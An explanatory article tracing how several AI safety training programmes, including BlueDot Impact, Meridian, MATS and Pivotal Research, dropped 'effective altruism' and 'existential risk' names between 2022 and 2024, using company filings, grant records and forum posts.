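# How AI safety training organizations dropped effective altruist and existential-risk names

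## Which AI safety training organizations changed their names, and what did the old names mean?

Between 2022 and 2024, several organizations that train people to work on AI safety changed their names. AI safety is research and policy work that aims to prevent artificial intelligence from causing serious harm, including harm to the whole human species. The organizations run courses, summer fellowships and research schemes in which newcomers work under a mentor. Many of these programmes began in or beside university groups that had "effective altruism" or "existential risk" in their titles. By mid-2024 most of them had dropped those words. The London Effective Altruism Hub had become Arcadia Impact, the Swiss Existential Risk Initiative had become Pivotal Research, and the company behind Effective Altruism Cambridge had become Meridian Impact. However, some of the changes described as renames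 were something else, and two of the new names still contained "existential risk".

### The ideas in the old names

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement and a set of associated organizations that use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good. It took its name in 2011. Much of its early work compared charities, for instance by how many lives a donation would save, but its members also treated career choice as a way to do good. In the student newspaper The Stanford Daily's *Stanford Existential Risk Initiative tackles global threats* (2020), Cooper Veit wrote that the movement favoured evidence over intuition and tradition and tried to steer college students into high-impact careers.

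An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a disaster that permanently ruins humanity's future. Stephen Luby, an epidemiologist who taught a Stanford course named "Preventing Human Extinction", told the newspaper that the worst outcomes short of extinction would be for humanity to lose its science and art with no hope of recovery. COVID-19, then in its first months, fell well short of this, and the course did not count it as an existential risk.

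Global catastrophic risk is a broader category than existential risk and includes any very large worldwide harm, whether or not humanity could recover. People in these programmes have often used the two terms interchangeably. Stanford's initiative had "existential" in its name, but its goal was to prevent global catastrophic risks. In Laidlaw Scholars Network's *Enabling Research in X-Risk*, a student who helped organize the initiative's summer fellowship borrowed a definition of existential risk that also covers mass death, if the survivors could not rebuild present living standards. A programme that swaps one term for the other may therefore not have changed its subject.

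Longtermism is the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority. Its defenders reason that, if humanity survives, nearly all the people who will ever live have yet to be born. If those lives matter as much as present ones, extinction would be far worse than the deaths of the people alive at the time. This argument is the usual link between effective altruism and existential risk. Kuhan Jeyapragasan, who led Stanford's student effective altruism group in 2020, called concern about extinction a natural extension of the movement's thought. Other people reach the same concern without longtermism. Paul Edwards, who taught the extinction course with Luby, came to it after thirty years of work on climate change and, before that, on the role of computers in nuclear war.

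Artificial intelligence was one of several existential risks. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher and a founder of effective altruism, estimated in his book *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity faced a one-in-six chance of existential catastrophe over the next century. He considered AI systems whose goals conflict with ours the largest risk, at one in ten. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises donors, reported in its profile *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* that Stanford students could join one reading group on Ord's book and another on AI safety.

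### From reading groups to fellowships, 2020 to 2022

Luby and Edwards first taught their course in 2019, and in its second year it had about 100 students. Someone from the effective altruism group then contacted Luby, as did Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), a grantmaker funded mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. These conversations led to the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, or SERI, which opened on 15 May 2020, according to the entry *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

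SERI offered undergraduates $7,500 each for a summer research project under a mentor, and Open Philanthropy agreed to pay for 10 to 20 of them. Accepting every proposal would have cost millions of dollars, The Stanford Daily reported, and their most common subject was climate change, not AI. *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative — Global Catastrophic Risk Education*, from Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, records a later grant of $1.5 million over two years, made in January 2021, for fellowships, research, career development and a speaker series.

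BlueDot Impact, now one of the largest providers of AI safety courses, began with a handful of Cambridge students in 2021, according to its founders' account in Impactpool's profile for job-seekers, *BlueDot Impact*. The students wanted to work on AI safety but found the main arguments scattered across the internet, with no courses, no career paths and few people to talk to, so they started reading groups. The founders were recalling this years later, and they have a reason to polish the story because the organization recruits, although it sells nothing. Still, it grew quickly, and BlueDot Impact's *About us* lists 400 participants for its 2022 AI safety course.

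Other groups paid people to do research. In 2022, the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative (CERI) ran a ten-week summer fellowship that was open to all aspiring researchers and had a track for AI projects. More than 60 per cent of the fellows that year were undergraduates. The Chicago School of Existential Risk used the local student effective altruism group's website to advertise a twelve-week fellowship on AI and biosecurity, which Open Philanthropy supported with $207,000.

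MATS, the Machine Learning Alignment Theory Scholars programme, was narrower and more technical. "Alignment" is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend, and MATS gave its scholars talks, workshops and a research mentor in that field. Open Philanthropy first supported the programme in November 2021. Its *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative SERI MATS Program* records that it recommended a further $1,008,127 for the second cohort.

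The early programmes drew on the same ideas and the same large funder. Effective altruists already saw career choice as a moral matter, the longtermists among them had a view about which careers mattered most, and the funder would pay the stipends. It was natural for the organizers to name their programmes after the ideas that had brought them together.

### SERI, BERI, CERI and CHERI

Four of the names, including SERI, CERI and CHERI, differ by only a letter or two. SERI was the Stanford initiative of professors and students. CERI, its Cambridge counterpart, began in April 2021 as a university project and came to support some programs with only student organizers and others with full-time staff. CHERI was the Swiss counterpart. Its first two letters are the country code for Switzerland, and its parent body was Effective Altruism Switzerland, according to an older version of the text in EA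 Forum's *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)*.

The initiatives had similar stated aims as well as similar acronyms. SERI set out to "foster engagement from students and professors to produce meaningful work" on humanity's future. The Swiss founders reused that sentence, adding "researchers" and, at the end, the mitigation of global catastrophic risks. Although they copied a model, each initiative had its own host and none was a branch of another.

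BERI, the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, differs from the others. It is a charity that supports researchers and university groups, and was never a student society. It belongs in this history because it ran MATS with SERI and received Open Philanthropy's grants for the programme. Early scholars could do the programme in Berkeley.

Both outsiders and insiders had trouble with these similar names. When the organizers of the Cambridge fellowship explained their new name, ERA, they listed CHERI, CERI, SERI, BERI and LERI, and complained about the time they spent telling people which one they were.

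### Renames, spin-outs and new organizations

In a rename, the same organization or legal entity keeps operating under a new name. In a spin-out, a project leaves its parent and becomes a separate organization, and the parent may keep its old name and its other work. People who worked together in one group can also found a new organization, in which case the older group still exists and may later change its own name.

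Cambridge had both a renamed organization, Meridian, and a new one, BlueDot Impact, which helps explain why accounts often confuse the two, most commonly by saying that EA Cambridge "became" BlueDot Impact. A British company keeps its registration number when its name changes, and these two have different numbers. Companies House's *Company Overview for MERIDIAN IMPACT CIC (13653958)* shows that Meridian dates from 30 September 2021 and was called Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC until 8 May 2024. (A CIC, or community interest company, is a British legal form for businesses with a social purpose.) BlueDot dates from 27 June 2023, according to Companies House's *Company Overview for BLUEDOT IMPACT LTD (14964572)*. BlueDot Impact also described itself as a new organization when it launched, writing that the team that had mainly run the earlier courses wanted a body that could "focus solely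 on the courses".

The Cambridge fellowship is harder to classify because its organizers announced ERA, short for Existential Risk Alliance, as a "spin-off" but also answered the question "Why rename CERI to ERA?" Their account fits a spin-off, since the fellowship left under a new name and CERI remained as a student group.

| Old name | New name | Date of change | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|---|
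| EA Cambridge's course team (AGI Safety Fundamentals, Alternative Protein Fundamentals) | BlueDot Impact | Announced by 13 December 2022; company registered 27 June 2023 | New organization, same people |
| CERI Fellowship | ERA (Existential Risk Alliance) | Announced 13 December 2022 | Spin-out |
| Chicago School of Existential Risk (CSXR) | Existential Risk Laboratory (XLab) | Between June 2022 and April 2023 | Rename, probably with a change of host |
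| London Effective Altruism Hub (LEAH) | Arcadia Impact | 14 November 2023 | Rename |
| SERI MATS | MATS | By 2 December 2023 | Spin-out, in stages |
| Swiss Existential Risk Initiative (CHERI) | Pivotal Research | By 4 April 2024 | Rename |
| Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC | Meridian Impact CIC | 8 May 2024 | Rename |

The dates for Meridian and Arcadia are the firmest because they are the days a registrar changed the legal names. Arcadia's date comes from Companies House's *Filing history for ARCADIA IMPACT CIC (14362810)*. Consistent with this date, Arcadia Impact told forum readers around the turn of the year that it had "recently rebranded" after more than a year as London EA Hub. The EA Forum (2022) lists ERA's announcement among its posts for 13 December 2022. BlueDot's announcement came at about the same time. A weekly digest of forum posts, supported by Rethink Priorities, a research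 organization in the movement, included BlueDot's launch alongside an invitation to an event on 13 December.

The Chicago change happened within a span of about ten months, but for MATS and Pivotal only a latest possible date is known. For MATS, that date comes from *MATS Summer 2023 Retrospective* (utilistrutil, Rocket and colleagues, 2023), which uses the phrase "MATS, formerly SERI MATS". The programme dropped only "SERI" from its name, but it was also changing partners. In a grant that followed its June 2023 support, Open Philanthropy described MATS as a collaboration between BERI and AI Safety Support, without mentioning SERI, and MATS now calls itself an independent programme. That sequence fits a spin-out better than a rename, even though the name changed before the separation was complete.

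In a call for applications due 21 April 2024, Pivotal's organizers announced that CHERI "is now" Pivotal Research. Tobias Häberli, one of the two new directors, had added the new name to the EA Forum page *Pivotal Research (prev. CHERI)* by 4 April. Pivotal Research described a rename, although the directors changed at the same time and the fellowship moved to London.

Chicago's is the least certain name change in the table. The fellowship had its new name by the time of XLab's *Applications open! UChicago Existential Risk Laboratory’s 2023 Summer Research Fellowship*, which set a deadline of 18 April 2023, and Open Philanthropy described the laboratory as "formerly known as" the Chicago School. Yet in 2023 the University of Chicago Magazine described XLab as a laboratory that the astrophysicist Daniel Holz was still planning, and which had grown out of his 2021 course "Are We Doomed?" Most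 likely, a student fellowship took the name of Holz's future laboratory and became its first working part. Whatever the exact order, the people involved were not trying to avoid the phrase "existential risk". Physics Today's *Multidisciplinary teams seek ways to mitigate existential threats* (2026) still uses the name Existential Risk Laboratory.

The table omits "AI Safety Fundamentals" because it was a course brand, never a separate organization, so merging it into BlueDot's main website was none of the three kinds of change. BlueDot Impact's *Course website consolidation* assured former students that the owner had not changed.

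FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was one of effective altruism's largest donors. It collapsed in November 2022 and filed for bankruptcy on the 11th. BlueDot and ERA announced their name changes within five weeks, and the London and Cambridge companies changed their legal names one year and eighteen months later, respectively. However, a BlueDot team member wrote under the launch post that the search for another name had started in summer 2021, more than a year before the collapse.

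## Did EA Cambridge become BlueDot Impact?

EA Cambridge did not become BlueDot Impact. The people who ran its online courses founded BlueDot in 2022 and took the courses with them. EA Cambridge remained a separate company, which kept its name until May 2024 and is now called Meridian. The confusion is understandable because the courses were probably the part of EA Cambridge that people outside the city knew best, and EA Cambridge's former leader now leads BlueDot.

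### The founders and the launch

That man, Dewi Erwan, discussed the new organization on the podcast Hear This Idea, in *Dewi Erwan on BlueDot Impact and Scaling High-Impact Organisations* (30 November 2022). The episode introduces him as a co-founder of BlueDot and the "previous Executive Director of Effective Altruism Cambridge". At the time, he was also advising the Cambridge Existential Risk Initiative on biosecurity, which is protection against dangerous diseases, whether natural or from a laboratory.

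Companies House lists him, under his full surname of Erwan Humphreys, as one of three people who control BlueDot Impact Ltd, along with James Bernardi and William Saunter. The company has no shares, so they control it through voting rights, and each holds between a quarter and a half of them. All three were in their mid-twenties when the company was formed.

In its launch post, BlueDot Impact wrote that its founders had been "primarily responsible for running previous rounds" of two courses, AGI Safety Fundamentals and Alternative Protein Fundamentals. AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do a very wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. Alternative proteins are foods that replace meat and other animal products. The launch post's description is the main evidence linking two of the founders, Bernardi and Saunter, to the Cambridge courses.

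The launch was probably in late November or early December 2022, but the exact day is uncertain. This estimate is based on the podcast, the weekly digest of forum posts that included the launch, and a reply to a reader's comment on the post, in which Erwan mentioned talks in "August and September of this year". Before the launch, the team had spent some months consulting teaching experts, helping participants meet one another and collecting opportunities for them to pursue afterwards. Open Philanthropy dates its earlier support for BlueDot to June 2022.

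The founders wanted to concentrate on the courses because they believed that many capable people wanted to work on important problems but needed help changing careers. Their solution was to bring these people together in a group for a sustained period, have them read and discuss the main literature of a field, and show them what jobs it offered. EA Cambridge also had a local community to look after, and most of that work would have done little for course participants in other countries. This plausibly explains why the founders created a new organization, but not why they chose its name.

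### A project of Effective Ventures

For its first months, BlueDot was not a separate legal entity. A registered charity, Effective Ventures Foundation (UK), acted as its fiscal sponsor, which meant that the charity received and managed BlueDot's money and was legally responsible for the project. The charity had previously been called the Centre for Effective Altruism. The course team had therefore moved from a local effective altruism group to a charity at the centre of the movement. BlueDot's name did not mention effective altruism, but William MacAskill, a philosopher who helped found the movement, was a trustee of the charity until September 2023.

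The charity's accounts suggest that BlueDot joined during the financial year ending 30 June 2023, probably well before the end of it. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2022* (2022) does not include BlueDot in its list of projects. Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2023* (2023) describes it as a new project. BlueDot's fund was empty on 1 July 2022, and the project had spent £417,233 by the end of the following June, which is a lot for a project that had only just joined. The 2023 report also dates the arrival to the previous financial year, but this looks like wording carried over from the older document.

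The founders registered BlueDot Impact Ltd in June 2023, but the project stayed with Effective Ventures for another eight months. It completed its spin-out on 29 February 2024, according to Effective Ventures Foundation (UK)'s *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 30 June 2024* (2024). This was its second spin-out, as the team had earlier taken the courses out of EA Cambridge.

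In November 2023, the trustees of Effective Ventures decided that every project should leave the charity, which would eventually close. They expected the departures to take one to two years. The decision covered both BlueDot and the Centre for Effective Altruism, by then the name of one of the charity's projects, so BlueDot's departure does not in itself show a break with effective altruism. However, BlueDot's founders had registered their company more than four months before the decision, so they may have been planning to leave anyway.

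BlueDot was also among the first to leave the charity. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, had completed its spin-out four weeks earlier. Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, followed at the end of August 2024, and the Centre for the Governance of AI in November. The trustees' only published reason was that independence would best serve the charity's purposes. They made the decision during an inquiry by the Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales. The inquiry had started in December 2022 after the collapse of FTX, one of the charity's funders. In May 2024, the Commission reported that the trustees had met their legal duties.

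BlueDot kept at least one connection to its former host. Companies House records that Joshua Axford became BlueDot's company secretary on 4 November 2023. A man of the same name had been secretary of Effective Ventures until February 2023. He is presumably the Joshua Axford who, according to Anti Entropy's *Announcing SparkWell*, directed operations teams at Effective Ventures and the Centre for Effective Altruism before co-founding Impact Ops, a consultancy that helps organizations with administration.

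### The company that stayed in Cambridge

Different people were in charge of the Cambridge company. Companies House's *Eve Ellen MCCORMICK* shows that McCormick was a director from the day the company was registered until 5 June 2023. Erwan led EA Cambridge for part of that time, but Companies House's *Dewi ERWAN HUMPHREYS* lists only one appointment for him, at BlueDot. He was evidently a senior employee in Cambridge, with the title of executive director but no seat on the company's board.

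Robert Harling became a director on 1 June 2023, and two weeks later Companies House received notice that he had replaced McCormick as the person controlling the company. No filing between the company's registration and its change of name records a BlueDot founder joining or leaving. In March 2023, some months after BlueDot's launch, the company moved its registered office from Wales to Sidney Street in central Cambridge, where it remains. The company would have had no need to make these changes if it had turned into BlueDot.

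The charity Effective Ventures dealt with both organizations in the same year, and its accounts treated them differently. It managed BlueDot's money as that of an internal project, but listed Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC among the outside institutions that received its grants. The Cambridge company's entry was negative £500,000 because it had repaid a grant from April 2022 after finding other funding.

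Harling was the company's controlling member when it dropped "effective altruism" from its name, as far as the filings up to that date show. He now heads the events team at the Centre for Effective Altruism, where his biography says he worked in Cambridge as "an EA community builder". He had no personal wish to leave the movement, whatever the company's reasons for renaming itself Meridian. The certificate at Companies House records the new name and the date, as is standard, and gives no reason. Meridian also gave no reason when it introduced itself to effective altruists later that year.

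### The choice of "BlueDot Impact"

BlueDot's founders said more about their name, but only because readers of the launch post asked. The first question was why they had chosen it when another project in biosecurity was already called BlueDot. Erwan replied that the team did not expect serious problems. They had discussed it with the other BlueDot in August and September and had taken advice from people inside and outside biosecurity. They always wrote "BlueDot Impact", never just "BlueDot", they presented themselves as an educational project, and their branding looked quite different.

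The reader was not satisfied, and asked whether the other BlueDot had been happy with the name or whether Erwan's team had gone ahead over its objections. Nobody answered in the thread. Another reader, who worked in biosecurity and knew both organizations, was "a little annoyed". The dispute had nothing to do with effective altruism, but it shows that the founders wanted this name enough to accept some friction with colleagues. Their precaution did not last, and by 2026 BlueDot Impact was calling itself just "BlueDot" on its website.

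Erwan also wrote that the team and the people it had surveyed "overwhelmingly preferred" the name to the alternatives. He did not say how many people answered, who they were or what other names they saw. The survey can't show whether anyone objected to "effective altruism", since it is unclear whether any of the names included the phrase.

Erwan said he had started to think about "alternative names" in summer 2021, but he did not say what they were alternatives to. A round of AGI Safety Fundamentals ran that summer, and Hear This Idea linked to a retrospective on it. Cambridge Effective Altruism CIC did not exist until the end of September, when its founders registered it with "effective altruism" in its legal name. By then, Erwan was already looking for another name for something. If EA Cambridge as a whole had wanted to drop the phrase, it could easily have done so when it registered the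 company.

Erwan most likely wanted a name for the courses, which were online and open to people who didn't live in Cambridge or belong to the movement. "EA Cambridge" would have been an odd name for an organization that only ran such courses, however popular effective altruism was. This is an inference from the dates and the format of the courses. The launch post and Erwan's replies don't mention the old name as a reason, but they don't rule it out.

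### From AGI Safety Fundamentals to a single BlueDot site

The BlueDot name mattered little at first to the people who took the courses. Erwan wrote in 2022 that the websites for individual subjects, such as the one for AGI Safety Fundamentals, were "currently the more public-facing brands". Those brand names had never included "effective altruism" or "existential risk", and the AGI Safety Fundamentals course kept its name when the team left Cambridge.

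The course brand later changed from AGI Safety Fundamentals to AI Safety Fundamentals. BlueDot was still using the old name when it published its launch post and had adopted the new one by its later announcement about the websites, but it gave no reason for the change in either. The broader term suits what BlueDot was teaching by then. In 2023 it added courses on AI governance (the laws, policies and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI), and much of that subject concerns systems well short of AGI.

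The choice of subjects changed more than the names did. At the end of 2022, Hear This Idea listed courses on AGI and alternative proteins, and an upcoming third on global catastrophic biological risks. The third launched as Biosecurity Fundamentals. Alternative Protein Fundamentals disappeared, and BlueDot later said that only its longest-standing followers would remember it. Alternative proteins appeal to effective altruists largely because they could spare farm animals from suffering. Without that course, BlueDot taught only about AI and biosecurity, the two subjects closest to existential risk. It now covered less of effective altruism, but had if anything moved closer to the concerns of the longtermists within it.

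After training 3,500 people in 110 countries, BlueDot Impact moved all its courses to one website under its own name. It explained that separate sites had divided the work of its technical staff, who had to copy every change from one to another. It also said that many students were taking courses in both AI safety and biosecurity, and that a single site would make it clearer that the same organization ran them all. These reasons are specific and believable, and the names that disappeared were "AI Safety Fundamentals" and "Biosecurity Fundamentals", so there is no need to look for a motive connected with effective altruism. In 2022 the course names had been more prominent than BlueDot's, but now every applicant saw the BlueDot name.

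### BlueDot's account of its own origins

"We started in 2021 as reading groups in Cambridge," BlueDot Impact wrote in the short history on its website in 2026. This is accurate and agrees with what the founders have said elsewhere about their student days, but the history doesn't mention that effective altruists started BlueDot. It also omits EA Cambridge, which Erwan led, and Effective Ventures, which was legally responsible for BlueDot for about a year.

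According to the next entry in the history, which is less exact, the founders set up BlueDot in 2022 and launched "our first AI safety course". AGI Safety Fundamentals had already run in summer 2021, and the launch post referred to "previous rounds". The 2022 course was the first only if the count leaves out what the same people had done in Cambridge before BlueDot.

Organizations often shorten their histories in this way, and someone deciding whether to take a free course may not care who the fiscal sponsor was. Still, Meridian, which has a similar past, gave its former name in the first line of its description. This may be partly because Meridian was writing for effective altruists on their own forum, where the old name would help people recognize it, while BlueDot's page is for anyone who might apply.

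BlueDot's stated purpose has also changed. In 2022 it wanted more people to work on "some of the world's most pressing problems", a familiar phrase in the effective altruism movement. Effective Ventures used almost the same words in its accounts for 80,000 Hours, the movement's best-known career advice service. By 2026 BlueDot's mission was to "build the workforce that protects humanity". Both versions aim to change people's careers, but the new one is narrower and more urgent, which fits an organization that no longer teaches about alternative proteins.

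BlueDot's founders left Cambridge to "focus solely on the courses", but it now also runs in-person programmes and gives grants to people who are changing careers or starting projects. It was based in London for a time before moving its headquarters to San Francisco. In 2026 it had 20 staff and planned to have 50 within a year, and more than 10,000 people had taken its courses.

Erwan has discussed effective altruism publicly. In the 2022 podcast he talked about the kinds of skilled people the movement lacked, and the episode's links included a section on "Effective Altruism Community Building". He was then speaking as someone who worked within the movement and wanted to improve it. The later evidence is thinner. On BlueDot Impact's own podcast, *BlueDot Stories*, Erwan interviewed Ryan Kidd, a co-executive director of MATS. The episode notes mention that Kidd discovered effective altruism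 during his doctorate, which suggests that BlueDot was not trying to hide any connection with the movement.

MATS's one-sentence biography, *Dewi Erwan*, describes Erwan as BlueDot's chief executive, with a focus on attracting talented people to AI safety. It omits his years at EA Cambridge, but it also includes nothing else about his life before BlueDot except that he came from Wales. Neither the biography nor the notes to the Kidd episode show what he now thinks of effective altruism.

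### Meridian and the EA Cambridge that remains

The company in Cambridge kept supporting a much wider range of effective altruist causes than BlueDot did. Late in 2024, Meridian invited "EAs and impact-focused people" to join its shared office, which had 30 standing desks and more than 100 members. Members included students, researchers and think-tank staff, and a grant from Open Philanthropy made membership free. AI safety was the most common interest, but other members worked on biosecurity, global health, animal welfare or the long-term future.

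Its programmes for January 2025 were just as varied. They included a fellowship on humanity's long-term future, a reading group on global health and development, a career planning course and a working group on biosecurity. In another programme, MARS, students and mentors from several countries did AI safety research together. A fellowship called Odyssey asked why some small groups of the past, such as the early Christians, had foreseen the future better than their contemporaries. Almost any effective altruism group could have offered all of these except Odyssey, and the company's work was still recognizably that of EA Cambridge eight months after it gave up the name.

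By autumn 2025 the emphasis had shifted. Meridian described itself on its events calendar as "focused on frontier risk", a phrase that usually refers to the dangers of the most advanced technologies, especially AI. Meridian hosted ten of the 20 events on the calendar that term. Seven were sessions of a course on language models and AI agents, and three were gatherings for people interested in AI safety, one of which it held with a biosecurity group. The company seems to have followed BlueDot towards AI and biosecurity in the year and a half after it changed its name, though 20 events are a small sample and reading groups may not have appeared on a public calendar.

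Seven of the other events had a different host, the student group "EA Cambridge", which still exists. EA Cambridge's *Our Committee*, online in the month the company became Meridian, introduced a third-year economics student as the group's president. He had joined in his first year through its introductory fellowship. Another committee member mainly ran the Cambridge Existential Risks Initiative, so the city's student groups still shared people. In autumn 2025, EA Cambridge opened the term with a social for its new fellowships, organized an online talk called "Existential Hope" and held weekly co-working sessions in Meridian's office.

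"EA Cambridge" has therefore been the name of two organizations, a company with paid staff that used it as its everyday name and a student group that uses the company's rooms. The company, Meridian, is right to call itself "formerly Effective Altruism Cambridge", but the student group still goes by EA Cambridge. The company's change of name may have made things easier for both, since they no longer had to share one, but neither has said that this was the purpose.

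The company has since grown. CorpSignals' *Meridian Impact Cic*, a summary of public company data with a disclaimer about possible errors, lists ten employees, six directors and current assets of about £3 million in 2026. Three of the directors, Lorenzo Pacchiardi, Richard Moulange and Glen Webster, joined in May 2026.

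## What changed when SERI MATS became MATS?

MATS found its first scholars through EA Cambridge's course on AI safety. In late 2021, organizers at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) asked the mentors of AGI Safety Fundamentals to recommend promising participants. They interviewed the candidates, selected some, and paid them to study AI alignment for ten hours a week. Two years later, the programme no longer had its Stanford partner and had shortened its name from "SERI MATS" to "MATS". Early in 2024, it began to operate as its own charity. Ryan Kidd and Christian Smith led the programme before the change and still lead it in 2026. Neither they nor SERI is known to have published a reason for the shorter name.

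### A Stanford programme in Berkeley

The trial lasted six weeks and had a single mentor, the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger. Participants worked through his reading list, then each wrote an essay explaining and extending an existing piece of research. Hubinger used these essays to decide who could go on to two months of original work. The organizers called the programme "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" (ML stands for machine learning). They chose the word "theory" because they wanted people to reason about alignment from first principles more than to run experiments on AI systems.

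SERI opened a second round in April 2022, with six mentors. Scholars would read for four weeks and try out a short project with a mentor. If that went well, they would spend eight weeks in Berkeley with free housing and office space. In *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022*, the organizers wrote that they wanted to support many approaches to alignment because nobody yet knew which would work. They believed that many capable people were kept out of the field by ordinary obstacles, such as a lack of contacts, peers or steady income. Because mentors' time was scarce, the organizers would "rather risk rejecting a strong participant than admitting a weak participant". This long statement of purpose mentioned existential risk only in SERI's name.

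*SERI MATS Program* (Kidd, Warlop and Smith, 2022) again presented the third round as SERI's. For the fourth, which closed to applications in May 2023, the organizers called MATS a joint initiative of SERI and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) (*SERI MATS Summer 2023 Cohort*). They also credited support from AI Safety Support, a charity that helps people enter the field, and Conjecture, a London AI company.

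### When "SERI" disappeared

The organizers dropped "SERI" from the name between early June and 20 October 2023, either during the summer cohort, which ran from June to the start of September, or while preparing for the next one. *Job ad SERI MATS is still hiring for our summer program*, which had a deadline of 12 June, used the old name. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, which opened applications for the next cohort on 20 October, called the programme "MATS (previously SERI MATS)".

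Authors can edit forum posts after publishing them, but an email from two weeks later supports the October date. The programme's community manager sent a notice to an academic mailing list on 3 November (Drew, 2023). He signed it "MATS" and linked to matsprogram.org, but his email address still ended in serimats.org. The December retrospective by utilistrutil and colleagues, which uses the phrase "formerly SERI MATS", therefore came at least a month after the change.

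Open Philanthropy dropped SERI from its grant descriptions at about the same time. In June 2023, it still called MATS "SERI's" programme in its grants to BERI and AI Safety Support. The first grants to leave SERI out were for the winter cohort. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2023) dates BERI's share of them to November. Grant descriptions can lag behind events, so the Stanford partnership may have ended somewhat earlier.

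### Stanford's part and the two sponsors

SERI supplied the original idea, the first organizers and the name under which the programme recruited. But the programme seems to have relied on BERI, a Berkeley charity, to handle its money, rather than on Stanford. Open Philanthropy made its main grant for each of the first three cohorts to BERI and named SERI as BERI's partner. BERI was founded in 2017 to give university research groups free services and support, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, so SERI was a natural client. MATS's *Financial Transparency* confirms that BERI was the programme's fiscal sponsor until 2024.

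AI Safety Support also did part of a fiscal sponsor's job, although MATS gives only BERI that title. AI Safety Support received grants for the programme from the fourth cohort onwards, and the organizers told applicants for winter 2023–24 that it would pay their $12,000 stipends. BERI presumably covered most of the other costs, such as staff, housing and offices. Open Philanthropy paid Conjecture, which had a smaller role, to provide office space and operations support in London, where some scholars continued their research after Berkeley.

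The programme's own legal entity, MATS Research, was formed in 2023, according to its 2024 tax return, which is reproduced on the charity data website Siviq. The return doesn't give the exact date, so MATS Research may have been formed before or after the organizers dropped the "SERI" prefix. It had no assets at the start of 2024. BERI sent it $1,000 on 29 January, apparently as a test payment, and $499,000 four days later. The programme was therefore calling itself MATS for at least three months before the new charity had any money.

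AI Safety Support stayed involved for longer. Open Philanthropy's *AI Safety Support* (2024) records two grants in May 2024 for the sixth and seventh cohorts. Open Philanthropy first donated directly to MATS Research on 11 June, according to MATS's list of donations. MATS Research reported no grants to individuals that year, so scholars' stipends probably still came through AI Safety Support.

| Period | Name in use | Partners or parent body | Main recipients of grants |
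|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2021 to early 2023 | SERI MATS | SERI and BERI | BERI |
| June 2023 | SERI MATS | SERI, BERI and AI Safety Support | BERI and AI Safety Support |
| October to December 2023 | MATS | BERI and AI Safety Support | BERI and AI Safety Support |
| 2024 | MATS | MATS Research, an independent charity | MATS Research and AI Safety Support |
| 2026 | MATS | MATS Research, with a British subsidiary | MATS Research |

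### The board

The programme got its own board when it became independent. The 2024 tax return lists Joshua Jacobson as president, Michael Aird as secretary and Abigail Olvera as treasurer, all unpaid and working about an hour a week. The return lists three voting members, all independent. Kidd and Smith, the salaried co-executive directors, therefore had no vote on the board.

The board seems to have changed since then. The list of people on MATS's 2026 website ends with four who do not appear to be staff: Aird, Olvera, Connor Campbell and Buck Shlegeris. They are probably the current directors, but only Aird's biography mentions a board seat. Jacobson is no longer listed.

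None of the four biographies mentions Stanford, but several show ties to other AI safety organizations. Campbell also chairs the board of BlueDot Impact. Shlegeris heads Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, and was a MATS mentor in the first cohort after the name change. Aird directs the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, another former project of Effective Ventures. Olvera is a former American diplomat who now runs a policy group in Washington.

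### Leaders, mentors and place

Kidd and Smith wrote the October 2022 announcement with Victor Warlop, and the December 2023 retrospective with others. Kidd is now chief executive and Smith chief operating officer. Warlop did not co-write the retrospective and is not on the 2026 website, so the leadership changed in part. The current head of the research team joined at the end of 2022, when the programme still belonged to SERI.

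The mentors changed about as much as they usually did. Ten of the 15 mentors in summer 2023 had also taught the previous winter. *Apply for MATS Winter 2023-24*, posted on the EA Forum, gave the final list for the next cohort, which had 13 individual mentors and a research group at New York University. Eight of the 13 were returning from the summer, including Hubinger, the only mentor in the original trial. The programme would probably have kept fewer of them if it had broken with its past.

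Losing the Stanford connection also made little difference to where scholars lived and worked, because they kept going to Berkeley. The larger change in location came later, when London, which had hosted only the extension phase, began to host main cohorts too.

The organizers barely changed the programme's stated purpose. In the June 2023 job advertisement, they wrote that they wanted to find and train people for "the world's most urgent and talent-constrained problem", reducing the risks from unaligned AI. The sentence appears again in the 2024 tax return and in *MATS Research*, a 2026 donation page. In a nearby phrase, the organizers offered scholars "financial support" in the advertisement, but on the donation page MATS offers to "connect" them with it, which is consistent with another organization paying the stipends.

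### What the letters stand for

The programme's research changed more than its aim. In spring 2023, the organizers said their main goal was to help scholars develop as "alignment researchers". The October call, the first known announcement without the prefix, instead said "AI safety researchers", a wider group that includes people who study how to regulate AI or test it for dangerous abilities. By 2026 the main goal was to "grow the AI safety & security research fields", and applicants could choose among seven tracks, including policy, biosecurity, founding new organizations, and theory, which had been the whole programme in 2021.

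The full name changed in the same direction. "ML Alignment Theory Scholars" had become "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" by the end of 2023. The ampersand separated alignment from theory, so the name could now cover experimental work on alignment. The old name was already too narrow. In summer 2023, a third of the final projects had involved demonstrations of AI behaviour or evaluations, which are tests of what a system can or will do. About a fifth had involved mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what happens inside an AI model.

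The letters in "MATS" may now have another meaning. MATS describes itself as a fellowship for people working on "alignment, transparency and security", which would fit the A, T and S. But it does not spell out the name, and elsewhere on its website it lists its fields as alignment, interpretability, governance and security. It also increasingly calls its participants "fellows", so the S may no longer stand for "scholars".

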